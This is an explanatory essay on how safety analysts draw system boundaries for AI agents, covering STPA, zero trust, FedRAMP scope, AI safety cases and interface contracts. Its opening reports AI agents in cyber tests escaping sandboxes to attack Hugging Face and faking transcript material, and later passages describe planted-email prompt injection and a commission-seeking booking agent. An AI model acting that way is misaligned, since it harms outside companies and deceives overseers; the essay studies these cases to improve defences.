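Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs. It announced more continuous monitoring of test transcripts and stricter checks on outside firms like Irregular. It also thinks a prompt that clearly stated which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, adds that the company temporarily halted training and made organizational changes.

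Neither company had a legal duty to tell Australia about such a break-in. Both acknowledged to Australia's parliament that notification was voluntary and said they would welcome a law, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In November, the government said it would make reporting mandatory and set up a regulator that can impose penalties. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

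### Few cases and no comparison

Almost everything known about these incidents comes from the companies whose agents caused them. The outside investigators had six days at OpenAI. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong criticized OpenAI's restrictive terms of access, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained faked material. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw to manipulate records of tool use changed the logs its graders and monitors rely on.

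It is also unclear how common such incidents are. Anthropic found them in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The UK AI Security Institute's figures from August are much higher, with 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, but an unsanctioned action is not necessarily a break-in at another company. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

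The tests also differed from ordinary use. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products. If the same reduction applied to the Hugging Face attack, about seven agents would have taken part instead of 700, though a few may be enough for an attack. Anthropic states that its public safeguards would have blocked the behavior in its incidents, but it gives no test results.

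None of these accounts compares how the agents behave with and without a separate credential for each agent and a check on every request. Such a comparison should be feasible, because after the incident OpenAI built a test that measures how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. The published results from that test compare prompts and surrounding software, but not access controls.

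## How safety and risk analysis draw the boundary of a system

To judge whether OpenAI's cyber test was safe, an engineer would first have had to decide what belonged to the test. The sandboxes obviously did. It was less clear whether to include Artifactory, the package service through which the agents got out, because it also served other work, or Hugging Face, because it was another company's platform. If the engineer had counted only the sandboxes, she could have called the test safe by assuming that Artifactory had no flaws, without examining it.

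A safety analyst has to draw the *safety system boundary*, which separates what she treats as the system from what she treats as the environment. Software security teams and government officials draw other boundaries, often around the same computers but for different purposes.

### Losses, hazards and control

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first decide which losses to prevent and where the system ends. They then model who or what controls each part, look for control actions that could lead to a loss, and work out why those actions might occur.

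A *loss* is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as the loss of a life, money or confidential data. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions in the environment are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas call a system an abstraction that the analyst conceives, so the analyst has to choose its boundary and can't read it off the physical equipment. They recommend including the parts over which the designers have some control, because engineers can't remove a hazard from something they can't influence.

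Their example is a nuclear power plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on how close the nearest city is. The plant's engineers can't control the wind and may have no say over where the city is, but they can control the release. The release is therefore the hazard, while the wind and the city belong to the environment. The engineers still have to account for the wind, by assuming it blows toward the city.

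The same reasoning applies to the clerk's assistant. The loss is the company's money, and the hazard is that its software pays an account that doesn't belong to the supplier. Strangers' emails are part of the environment, and the worst case is a convincing fake. "The model follows a planted instruction" describes only one possible cause, so it would be a poor description of the hazard. A typing error in the supplier records could also send the money to the wrong account, and Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who name a cause too early tend to overlook others.

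The next step is the *control structure*, a model of the system as a set of feedback loops. The clerk instructs the assistant, the assistant instructs the payment system, and reports come back the other way. The model shows that the clerk learns about payments from a list the assistant writes. If the list gives names and amounts but no account numbers, she can't notice the fraud. STPA is meant to catch such accidents, in which every component works as its designers intended but the design as a whole is unsafe.

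The boundary also affects who is accountable for a loss. Designers are responsible for hazards inside it but can only state their assumptions about what lies outside, and somebody else may have to make those assumptions true. The assumptions still need scrutiny, because *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists flawed assumptions and interactions between systems among the causes that STPA can help anticipate. Others may be able to control what designers cannot, and Leveson and Thomas count regulation, insurance and the courts among the possible controls on safety.

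A loss can occur outside the system boundary. The *STPA Handbook* lists damage to objects outside the vehicle under analysis among its sample losses. OpenAI's engineer could therefore have counted harm to Hugging Face as a loss without treating Hugging Face as part of her system. Artifactory, by contrast, belonged inside the boundary under the rule about control, because OpenAI ran it.

The rule is less clear when control is partial. A company that rents a model chooses which model to use and writes the system prompt, but does not control how the provider trains the model. "Some control" could justify placing the model inside or outside the system boundary, as long as the analyst records the choice and her assumptions about whatever is left outside.

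### Three lines around the same computers

A *trust boundary* is a line between parties with different levels of trust. Developers draw these lines during *threat modeling*, in which they search a design for ways to attack it. Wherever data or requests cross a trust boundary, they ask what the receiving side should check.

Zero trust produces many more of these trust boundaries. The US government's Trusted Internet Connections program once required agencies to consolidate and monitor their outside connections. Rose and colleagues explain that its first two versions treated everything inside the perimeter as trusted, which amounts to one big trust boundary around an agency. The third version lets agencies define trust zones differently and place checks at several enforcement points along the data's path.

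An *authorization boundary* is an administrative line. In US federal agencies, a senior official must accept the risk of running an information system before it goes into operation. The boundary contains all the components that this official approves as one system and excludes connected systems that have their own approval, according to NIST's glossary entry *information system boundary*. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37 Revision 2) describes the current process. According to a passage of SP 800-37 quoted by the software company Rise8, agencies have a lot of freedom in drawing the line, but the components inside it are generally under the same direct management.

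NIST's glossary gives "authorization boundary" as a synonym for "system boundary." An agency employee who asks a safety engineer for "the system boundary" may therefore expect the authorization boundary and get a different one.

| Line | What it separates | Who draws it | What crossing it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust boundary | Parties with different levels of trust | Developers and security staff | The receiving side should check the data or request |
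| Authorization boundary | Components that one official approves from everything else | The agency that runs the system | The data reaches something that this approval doesn't cover |
| Safety system boundary | What the analysis treats as the system from its environment | The safety analyst, usually by what the designers control | The designers have to rely on an assumption about the other side |

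The three lines can coincide, as they roughly would for an isolated machine in a locked room. For an agent they usually won't. Suppose the clerk works for a federal agency that pays its suppliers through another department's payment service. One official has approved the mailbox, the assistant, the supplier records and a budget program as a single system. Other officials have approved the payment service and the rented model. The safety analysis is about payments to suppliers, and its analyst has decided to include the model. Each row below follows one arrow that an engineer might draw on a diagram of this setup:

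| Arrow on the diagram | Trust boundary | Authorization boundary | Safety system boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's email → mailbox | Crosses | Crosses | Crosses |
| Assistant → rented model | Crosses | Crosses | Stays inside, since the agency chooses the model and its instructions |
| Assistant → supplier records | Crosses, because a gateway checks each request | Stays inside | Stays inside |
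| Assistant → payment service | Crosses | Crosses | Stays inside, since the agency sets the rules for its own payments there |
| Supplier records → budget program on the same server | Stays inside, because both are in one implicit trust zone | Stays inside | Crosses, since the budget program has no part in paying suppliers |

The fraudster exploits the third arrow. A gateway stands in front of the records, but the approving official and the safety analyst treat this traffic as internal to a single system. An analyst who studied only inputs from outside the system would miss the change to the account number.

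The table also leaves out a trust boundary that no gateway can guard. A threat model should separate the clerk's instructions from the fraudster's email because they deserve very different levels of trust. But the assistant sends both to the model in a single prompt, and an enforcement point can't be placed inside a prompt, so the agency can only check the requests the model then makes.

### What zero trust changes for the approving official

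In a short passage in Section 6.1 of NIST SP 800-207, Rose and colleagues write that moving to zero trust may change an agency's authorization boundaries because it adds new components, such as the policy engine, policy administrator and enforcement points, and reduces reliance on the network perimeter. They add that the overall risk management process will not change.

Before the move to zero trust, for instance, an official might approve a payroll application together with the firewall and everything behind it. Afterward, one policy engine may decide on access to payroll, supplier records and the travel system. The agency can include the engine in one of these systems or approve it separately and treat it as a connected system. If it approves the engine separately, payroll's boundary no longer contains the component that decides who can access payroll.

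The risk management process stays the same because agencies must still decide how much risk is acceptable. An agency could cut a resource off from the network and let staff use it only at a terminal connected to it, but Rose and colleagues consider this too restrictive in most cases. The agency therefore has to identify the remaining risk and either accept or reduce it. NIST later published an overview of the framework for people who work on zero trust but don't know risk management. The overview's claim that the process won't change is plausible, since the process gives agencies so much freedom over where to draw the boundary. However, the overview is meant for agencies' own networks, where an official has the authority to approve or refuse each component.

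### FedRAMP gives up the single boundary diagram

FedRAMP, the US government program that assesses the security of cloud services for federal agencies, has stopped using the authorization boundary for its own assessments. Its *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* (2025), a draft for public comment, explains that the term caused confusion. A FedRAMP assessment covers the cloud service, but an agency using the service has to approve it together with parts of its own environment, so the agency's boundary always contains more. The draft also says the old terms came from traditional systems, in which a physical or logical boundary often contained the flow of information.

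The replacement is a test that the provider applies to each resource. Under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), a resource is in scope if it is likely to handle federal customers' data, or likely to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that data. "Resource" is a broad term that covers staff and procedures as well as machines. If a third party's resource meets the test, the provider has to document:

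- how it uses and configures the resource;
- why it uses it;
- how it reduces the possible effect on federal data;
- what other controls compensate for the remaining risk.

FedRAMP introduced the test in stages. Under an earlier version of the rule, it applied from May 30, 2025, to services in FedRAMP 20x, a newer certification track, and providers on the older track, Rev5, could switch to it voluntarily from January 12, 2026. The current rules date from June 24, 2026. They have been binding for new 20x certifications since July 4 and will be binding for new Rev5 certifications from January 1, 2027. Already certified services must also comply from that January date, with a grace period until their next independent assessment. FedRAMP's summary of the changes says the new scope "reduces reliance on a single traditional Authorization Boundary Diagram", so diagrams may well survive.

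A resource's effect on data now matters more than its place on a network, which is close to how a safety analyst thinks. The test has limits for agents. Software that a provider delivers for an agency to install on its own machines is out of scope if the provider shares no responsibility for running it. An assistant program on the clerk's laptop could therefore be out of scope, while the cloud service that runs its model would be in scope. The word "likely" also leaves room for judgment, and the provider makes the first judgment. The test covers only federal customers' data, so if an agency's agent broke into a company like Hugging Face, the harm to that company would not by itself bring anything into scope.

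Agencies still draw their own authorization boundaries under the older rules. A FedRAMP certification provides information about the cloud service to the agency's official, who decides whether the agency may use it.

### Where AI safety cases put the line

Developers of AI models have started to use the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). The usual definitions include the setting. Buhl and colleagues require the system to be safe enough "in a given operational context", and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the claim to deployment in a given context. Anthropic has adopted a definition from what was then the UK AI Safety Institute,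 which specifies safety for a given application in a given environment.

The claim that a model is safe is incomplete without a description of the system it covers. A developer can draw the boundary around the model, around the model and the software that runs it, or around a whole deployment with its servers and users, and the evidence has to come from the same system as the claim. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, resisted prompt injection far better in a restricted coding environment than when it operated a graphical interface.

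*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) uses the widest of these boundaries, the *macrosystem*, which includes all the AI systems and supporting infrastructure that a developer wants to deploy. The developer first defines the macrosystem and then names outcomes that must not occur, such as a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaving the server. Next, it justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that companies allowed to fine-tune the model will obey the terms of service. After that, it considers what the AI systems themselves might do. Because a macrosystem can contain millions of models, the developer divides it into subsystems.

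This order resembles STPA's, with outcomes in place of losses and hazards, and assumptions about the environment. But the two methods decide differently what is inside the system. Clymer and colleagues include what the developer wants to deploy, so the many outside services that the macrosystem interacts with are part of the setting. If the accounting firm in the chain of three agents had built its document reader on a rented model, the model's developer might have to assume that the firm gives the reader only narrow access. The security of the weights is also an assumption in this method, and any later argument about the models' behavior depends on it.

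*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is a narrower example. Debate is a proposed training method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. The sketch concerns one slightly superhuman system that a developer uses internally to automate AI research. Most of its evidence would come from training, but the argument also requires a *low-stakes* setting, roughly one where no single mistake does great harm. This assumes a sufficiently secure environment, so a boundary around the model alone would leave out something the argument depends on. If the system could reach other companies' servers, as OpenAI's agents did in July, training that made it reliable on average might no longer be enough. The paper discusses extending the argument to high-stakes settings, where it would need stronger guarantees.

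### OpenAI's training runs

OpenAI's earlier rules focused on models it had already deployed. The risk process in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applies to models released externally and "in some cases internally", where a model might get around oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in internal tests, and it isn't clear that this process would have covered them. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger monitoring, alignment and containment across all stages of training.

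On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring written safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI calls full safety cases a "north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

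The boundary in these guidelines is much wider than a sandbox. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that developers should secure the sandboxes, the research infrastructure that hosts them and the outer perimeter. They should also run test attacks on every service the model could touch during training, such as a cache of internet pages. Artifactory would clearly have been inside the boundary under that rule.

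Much of the argument still rests on containment, and OpenAI seems to accept that containment can fail after approval. According to 卜 (Bu), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a newly found vulnerability that could invalidate the safety case should trigger a plan to pause all affected runs. Another staff member must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and each senior leader who reviews it can veto the run. The safety case therefore has named people who are accountable for it, just as an authorization boundary has a responsible official. But these reviewers work for OpenAI, and the harm may fall on another company. The guidelines also require OpenAI to notify affected third parties as soon as possible, which helps only after an incident.

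The guidelines cover reinforcement learning only, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes three stages, and the claims rest on different safeguards in each:

- In **research**, models train in sandboxes with no live internet access. OpenAI relies heavily on this containment because it isn't yet sure of a new model's alignment.
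- In **internal deployment**, employees use the model for practical work, and OpenAI monitors every such deployment that involves tools.
- In **external deployment**, customers use the model, for instance in the coding agent Codex on their own computers. Alignment and system-level controls become more important as the model's access grows.

A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to break out of the research environment. These attempts are better evidence of containment than a diagram, but a failed attempt shows only that those models didn't find a way out.

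Evidence from one stage doesn't automatically carry over to the next. A test showing that a model can't reach the internet from OpenAI's cluster is irrelevant once the model runs on a customer's laptop. OpenAI says it judges at each stage whether its protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. The clerk's employer controls part of her assistant's access, because it decides whether to connect the model to her mailbox, the supplier records and the payment system.

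## Whether zero trust makes a single safety boundary obsolete

The clerk's assistant depends on a rented model, an outside document reader, a payment service and a bank, and her employer can't change how any of them works. Zero trust seems to make it unnecessary to decide which of them belong inside the safety boundary, because each owner checks every request.

### The case for obsolescence

The case has four premises. It is a reconstruction, not the stated position of any particular researcher:

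1. An agent's tools and partners can change during a task.
2. They belong to different owners.
3. Each owner decides alone who may use what it owns.
4. No analyst sees everything the agent will touch.

Therefore nobody can draw a boundary in advance that contains everything relevant to safety, and the owners should rely on checking each request instead.

The premises are plausible. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) mention that some people expect agents to find their own tools on an open market. The clerk's assistant might look for a currency converter when an invoice arrives in euros, months after the analyst has finished her work. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes agents from different vendors that act on the same files, calendars and payment workflows, one by clicking through screens and another by calling programs directly.

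Nguyen and Husain designed their trust system for organizations with no common authority above them, so each one judges incoming requests itself. In their simulation, attestation happened only once, when a request first entered the federation. If the request moved to agents in other organizations, nobody checked what those agents were running.

The premises support only part of the conclusion. A boundary drawn once, before the task, will probably leave something out, but it doesn't follow that checks on each request can replace it. An analyst uses a safety boundary to decide what to examine, whereas a gateway uses an access check to decide whether to allow one request. A company could therefore have excellent gateways and still never have examined how its payments might go wrong.

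### What zero trust still needs

Zero trust doesn't remove boundaries. Rose and colleagues observe that many definitions stress the removal of wide perimeters, yet most still describe zero trust in terms of perimeters, such as "micro-perimeters" around single resources. Agents add more lines. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) identifies seven trust boundaries in open agent systems:

- between the user and the agent;
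- between the agent and the content it reads;
- between planning and execution;
- between the agent and its tools;
- between the running software and its host machine;
- between stored memory and future sessions;
- between the organization and its software suppliers.

The boundary around memory is awkward for an analyst because it has to cover events at different times. If the assistant saved a note in March that the printing firm had changed banks, a payment in May could go wrong even though nothing suspicious happened that day.

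*OpenAgentFlow* proposes a single boundary for all the agents in a shared user environment, at the point where an agent's action would reach a screen, a program or the operating system. But this is an enforcement boundary, and it doesn't cover what happens afterward, such as what a bank does with a payment.

Zero trust also needs an owner. Rose and colleagues expect an enterprise to define its resources, its members and the access those members need. That list is already a kind of boundary, and the enterprise's control stops there. The clerk's employer can refuse to send invoices to the accounting firm's reader, but the employer's gateway can't make the firm delete copies the firm already has.

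Correctly granted access can do harm even when one owner controls every tool. Doshi et al. describe a calendar agent that can list events, change events and send email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it conflicts with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's email to the user's colleagues reveals the appointment. The agent has permission for every step, and there is no attacker. To anticipate the leak, somebody has to consider the three tools together and count the colleagues among the people the agent affects.

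Finally, somebody has to be accountable for the result. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) point out in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that the law doesn't generally recognize an agent as a person who must answer for a breach, though the people or companies behind it may remain liable. After the fraud, every company in the chain might be able to show that it made the right access decision, but the printing firm would still be owed $8,200, and the clerk's employer would have to find out why.

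### The assistant inside three boundaries

An analyst could draw the boundary around the model, around everything the employer deploys, or around the whole payment chain. The chain includes the accounting firm, the payment service and the bank. The hazards and causes in this table are hypothetical:

| Boundary | What she can find | What she misses |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The model follows a planted instruction, or reads $8,200 as $82,000 | Whether the assistant can change a bank account, and whether anyone would notice |
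| The employer's deployment | The assistant reads strangers' mail and can also edit supplier records. The clerk's list of payments has no account numbers | The payment service changes how it handles duplicate requests |
| The whole payment chain | The employer and the bank each rely on the other to match the supplier's name with the account number | Faults inside companies that she can't inspect, and services that join later |

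Developers can test a model thousands of times, and the results help a company choose one. But *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) explains that tools change the risk. A model on its own can produce unsafe text, while one with tools can read files, call other programs and trigger further actions. If a model resists 98% of planted instructions, that figure is the same for an assistant that only summarizes mail and one that pays invoices, even though the possible losses are very different.

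If the analyst draws the boundary around the deployment, the employer can act on the findings, for example by taking away the permission to edit bank accounts or by adding account numbers to the clerk's list. This boundary also fits the rule in the *STPA Handbook* that the system should include what its designers have some control over. If the employer can do only one analysis, it should probably choose this one.

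A change outside an employer's system boundary can still cause a failure. Suppose the employer's AI assistant asks a payment service to pay a printing firm, and sends the same request again after a minute because the service is slow. When the employer tested this in January, the service recognized the duplicate and paid once. In June, the service starts to recognize duplicates only if they arrive within ten seconds. The next time the service is slow, the employer pays the printing firm twice, even though nothing inside its boundary has changed.

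In the payment chain, the analyst can compare what the companies expect of each other. The employer assumes that the bank will reject a payment if the account isn't in the printing firm's name. The bank pays by account number alone and expects its customers to have checked the name. The fraudster therefore gets the money, even though each company's own analysis may look sound.

The wide boundary has drawbacks, though. The analyst needs confidential information from several companies and can't order any of them to change. Her analysis goes out of date whenever the assistant starts using another service. She may also draw the assistant as a single box on a diagram of the whole chain and overlook that the clerk's instructions and the fraudster's email enter the same prompt.

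### Why more checks may not help

A defender of the obsolescence argument could reply that nobody needs to find all these hazards if a bad payment has to pass enough checks. Suppose there are three, at the assistant's gateway, in the employer's accounting software and at the payment service. The numbers here are illustrative. If each check misses 5% of fraudulent payments and the checks fail independently, all three miss

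0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or 0.0125%. That is one fraudulent payment in 8,000.

Now suppose all three get their list of approved accounts from the same policy source, and in 1% of cases that source wrongly approves the fraudster's account. All three checks then let the payment through. If q is the failure rate of the shared source, m the miss rate of each check and n the number of checks, the overall miss rate is

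P = q + (1 − q)mⁿ.

With these numbers, P = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125, or about 1%. This is 81 times the rate for independent checks.

| Illustrative setup | Missed, per million fraudulent payments |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 125 |
| Three checks, shared source fails 1% of the time | 10,124 |
| Four checks, shared source fails 1% of the time | 10,006 |
| Three checks, shared source fails 0.5% of the time | 5,124 |

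Adding a fourth check stops only 118 more payments per million, while halving the failure rate of the shared source stops 5,000 more. An analyst who considers each gateway separately has no reason to notice this difference.

An attacker corrupts the shared source deliberately. The fraudster got the assistant to replace the printing firm's account number in the supplier records with his own. Every later check against "the account on file" therefore confirms his account, no matter how many checks there are.

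Researchers who design these checks often assume that the shared parts work. Khan and Syed treat the policy source, the delegation records, and the decision and enforcement components as trusted, exclude attackers who control them, and assume that every protected operation passes through an enforcement point. *Agentao* (2026) presents software for running agents under policy rules and notes that the software's protection depends on correct policies, accurate tool descriptions, the host program and the operating system. Such assumptions are normal in research, but in a real deployment someone has to ensure that they hold.

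Checks can also miss the same attack even when they share no data. A hidden instruction, for example, passes checks on identity, certificates and configuration. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, turning on all the layers raised the share of contained attacks from 43% to 84%, but the layers mostly stop different attacks, so their success rates don't multiply.

### Systems without a single owner

In a middle position between one boundary and none, each owner analyzes its own part and writes down what it assumes about the others, and somebody compares the assumptions. Engineers were working on similar arrangements long before AI agents existed.

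Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, proposes two criteria for a *system of systems*. The parts must be able to do useful work on their own (operational independence), and their owners must actually run them for their own purposes (managerial independence). Size, complexity and distance don't matter. An air defense network can qualify if its radars and missile batteries can and do operate separately, but a single missile can't, because its motor and sensor don't do useful work on their own. The payment chain qualifies easily, since the bank has other customers and would carry on without the clerk's employer.

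Maier distinguishes three types by how much central control there is. The examples in the last column extend his types to agents:

| Type | Central control | Maier's example | Agent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager runs the whole for a set purpose | Air defense network | Several departments' agents under one company's security office |
| Collaborative | A central body can't compel the parts, which cooperate more or less voluntarily | The Internet | The payment chain, if the companies agree on rules |
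| Virtual | No central manager and no agreed purpose | The World Wide Web | Agents that pick strangers' tools on an open market |

Maier warns that builders who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one have less control than they believe and may count on cooperation that doesn't happen. An employer makes this mistake if its safety analysis simply requires the payment service to keep its January rule on duplicates. Builders can also misjudge whether they have a system of systems at all. Maier's example is the International Space Station, which falls between a single system and a system of systems. Different national agencies built its parts, but it needed one particular Russian component to stay in orbit. The overall development organization had limited influence on whether Russia delivered that component on time. A station that could lose any one part and still work would have needed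 costly redundancy.

Maier argues that when the parts are this independent, only the interfaces are left to design. He praises the MPEG group for standardizing how to decompress digital video while leaving compression to each company. The companies could still compete, so they had a reason to join. The payment chain might likewise need common rules on duplicates and account names, but not on which model anyone uses. Maier also notes that the Internet relied on participants' good intentions, so nodes that misbehaved, deliberately or by accident, could harm it. An agent that falls for a fake email could harm the payment chain in the same way.

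SEBoK's *Architecting Approaches for Systems of Systems*, part of a reference guide for systems engineers, says that in systems of systems other than the directed type, the architect may know only part of each component, and the system of interest may be less clear. Each component's owner decides whether to change it. Sommerville's *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems* likewise describes separate organizations that manage their parts by their own policies and rules.

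All this supports the premises about separate owners and partial knowledge. But these engineers focus their analysis on the interfaces rather than concluding that the whole can't be analyzed.

### Promises at the interfaces

A *modular safety case* divides one safety argument into parts. Each module has its own boundary, and its authors list what they claim and what they rely on from other modules. An *assume-guarantee contract* makes this more exact. It pairs an assumption A about a component's surroundings with a guarantee G that the component meets as long as A holds. The employer can rely on the payment service if

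G(service) ⇒ A(employer),

meaning that whenever the service keeps its guarantee, the employer's assumption is true. In the hypothetical payment chain, the comparison might look like this:

| The employer assumes | The other company guarantees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The payment service never pays the same invoice twice | It rejects duplicates that arrive within ten seconds | Too weak |
| The document reader opens only the image it receives | It opens only that image and deletes it within a day | Sufficient |
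| The bank rejects a payment if the name and account don't match | Nothing | Nobody stands behind the assumption |

The employer could now find the duplicate payment problem before it pays anyone twice, and have the assistant check a payment's status before repeating it. If a company announces a change to a guarantee, the other companies only need to review the modules that rely on that guarantee.

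Somebody still has to look at all the contracts together, because two of them can depend on each other. Suppose the employer guarantees correct supplier records if the reader extracts invoices correctly, and the accounting firm guarantees correct extraction if the supplier records are correct. Both companies can meet their guarantees even if the records and the extractions are wrong. Checking for such circular guarantees is much less work than analyzing every company from the inside.

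Ciliberto and colleagues use software to enforce the contract. Before each tool call, an agent must supply a mathematical proof that the call complies with the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. The agent does the work of finding the proof, which may be hard, but nobody has to trust the agent because the proof is easy to check.

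In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. Spending must stay within 2,000 euros, the passport may go only to the consulate, and every hotel needs a rating of at least 7 out of 10 from a model and prompt that both sides fix in advance. The agency's agent tries to book a partner hotel that pays it commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating yet, and the hotel then scores 5, below the minimum. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to another address. The Airlock blocks this too, and it doesn't need to recognize the email as an attack to do so.

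Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold even for a malicious agent, but their proof assumes that the tools behave as modeled. The travel contract, for example, assumes that the hotel will charge no more than the booking amount. If the hotel adds a fee anyway, the family overspends even though the agent's proof was correct. They therefore record each remaining assumption along with a party that agrees to answer for it, which is more than an ordinary access policy provides. They also concede that enforcement can't fix an agreement whose terms are wrong, and they develop the method for one agent under one contract, while the payment chain would need several.

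The method fails when an outside service makes no promise, as with the bank in the table. The employer can then stop using the service or assume the worst, as engineers at a nuclear plant assume that the wind blows toward the city. It can also add its own control, such as having the clerk phone the supplier about every new account number. Testing the service helps less, because a test shows only how the service behaved at the time.

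Guarantees about tools are particularly scarce. Doshi and colleagues report that the Model Context Protocol has only minimal, optional labels for what a tool does, and that its guidance is to treat tools as untrusted. They want to require labels for a tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and how far its output can be trusted. A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but for tools from an open market it would need certified labels or a list of trusted vendors.

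Contracts also cover only planned connections. A list of interfaces for OpenAI's cyber test would not have included Hugging Face's production servers, because the agents weren't supposed to reach them. The developer must separately claim that its agents can't reach anything off the list, and that claim depends on containment.

Part of the obsolescence argument describes a choice that the employer doesn't have to make. An agent's partners change during a task only if somebody lets it find new ones. Doshi and colleagues deliberately study agents with one narrow task, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that can do anything. For the calendar agent, they adapted STPA. They listed the people affected, including the other attendees, worked out what each could lose, and turned the results into two rules:

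- no email may contain details that are private to somebody other than its recipient, unless the user authorizes it;
- an email to every attendee must directly follow each change to an event.

They tested a formal model of the agent and its tools with Alloy, a program that searches for sequences of steps that violate a stated requirement. Alloy quickly found leaks when the rules were left out, but found none among sequences up to a limited length when they were included. The agent could still move a meeting and notify people under the rules. These results are preliminary because they come from a model, and the software to enforce the rules on real agents had not yet been built. But they suggest that a company can draw a usable boundary if it first limits the task and the tools.

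### Industrial plants keep a separate safety function

Plant operators have to combine zero trust with an older tradition of safety engineering. Their control computers are *operational technology*, programmable systems that monitor or control physical processes. A chemical plant may also have a *safety instrumented function*, such as a sensor and a valve that release excess pressure regardless of what the ordinary controls are doing.

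ISAGCA's *Zero Trust Outcomes Using ISA/IEC 62443 Standards* (2024), a white paper from an industry alliance for automation security, states that zero trust must never override or interrupt safety functions. The ISA/IEC 62443 standards also protect the ordinary control function and the operator's ability to see and operate the equipment. In systems that need high availability, security measures must not impair any of these unless a risk assessment supports it. Safety may also require physical separation where software rules would be enough for an office network.

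CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US departments and agencies, similarly recommends using zero trust alongside safety protocols, not in place of them. It recommends separating control systems from safety systems so that an intruder in one can't easily disable the other. It also recommends that each network zone be able to keep its critical functions running without outside networks, and that changes to zero trust policies go through the plant's formal change process, which includes a safety review.

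Offices and plants differ most in what happens when a check fails. Khan and Syed's model refuses a request if required security information is missing. That is usually right for a supplier payment, because the clerk can pay tomorrow, but an operator who needs to open a valve can't wait for a policy engine to come back online. CISA therefore calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests documented procedures and possibly special accounts that expire quickly and leave a detailed record. Those accounts are a security risk that the plant accepts for safety.

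Zero trust guidance from the US Defense Department's chief information officer (DoD CIO) also has a boundary. It covers the electrical distribution that powers a weapon system but not the system's internal targeting or firing controls, which are to get separate guidance.

The comparison with agents is imperfect. A plant usually has one operator, and its engineers can often define a safe state, such as a closed valve. The payment chain has several owners, and a half-finished payment may not be safe for all of them. Still, the employer could borrow the idea of a separate safety function by having the bank hold the first payment to any account until a named employee has phoned the supplier. The bank would keep its own list of accounts the employer has already paid, and the employee would use the phone number from the original paper contract. The hold would still work if someone had tampered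 with the supplier records, because neither the bank nor the employee would rely on them.
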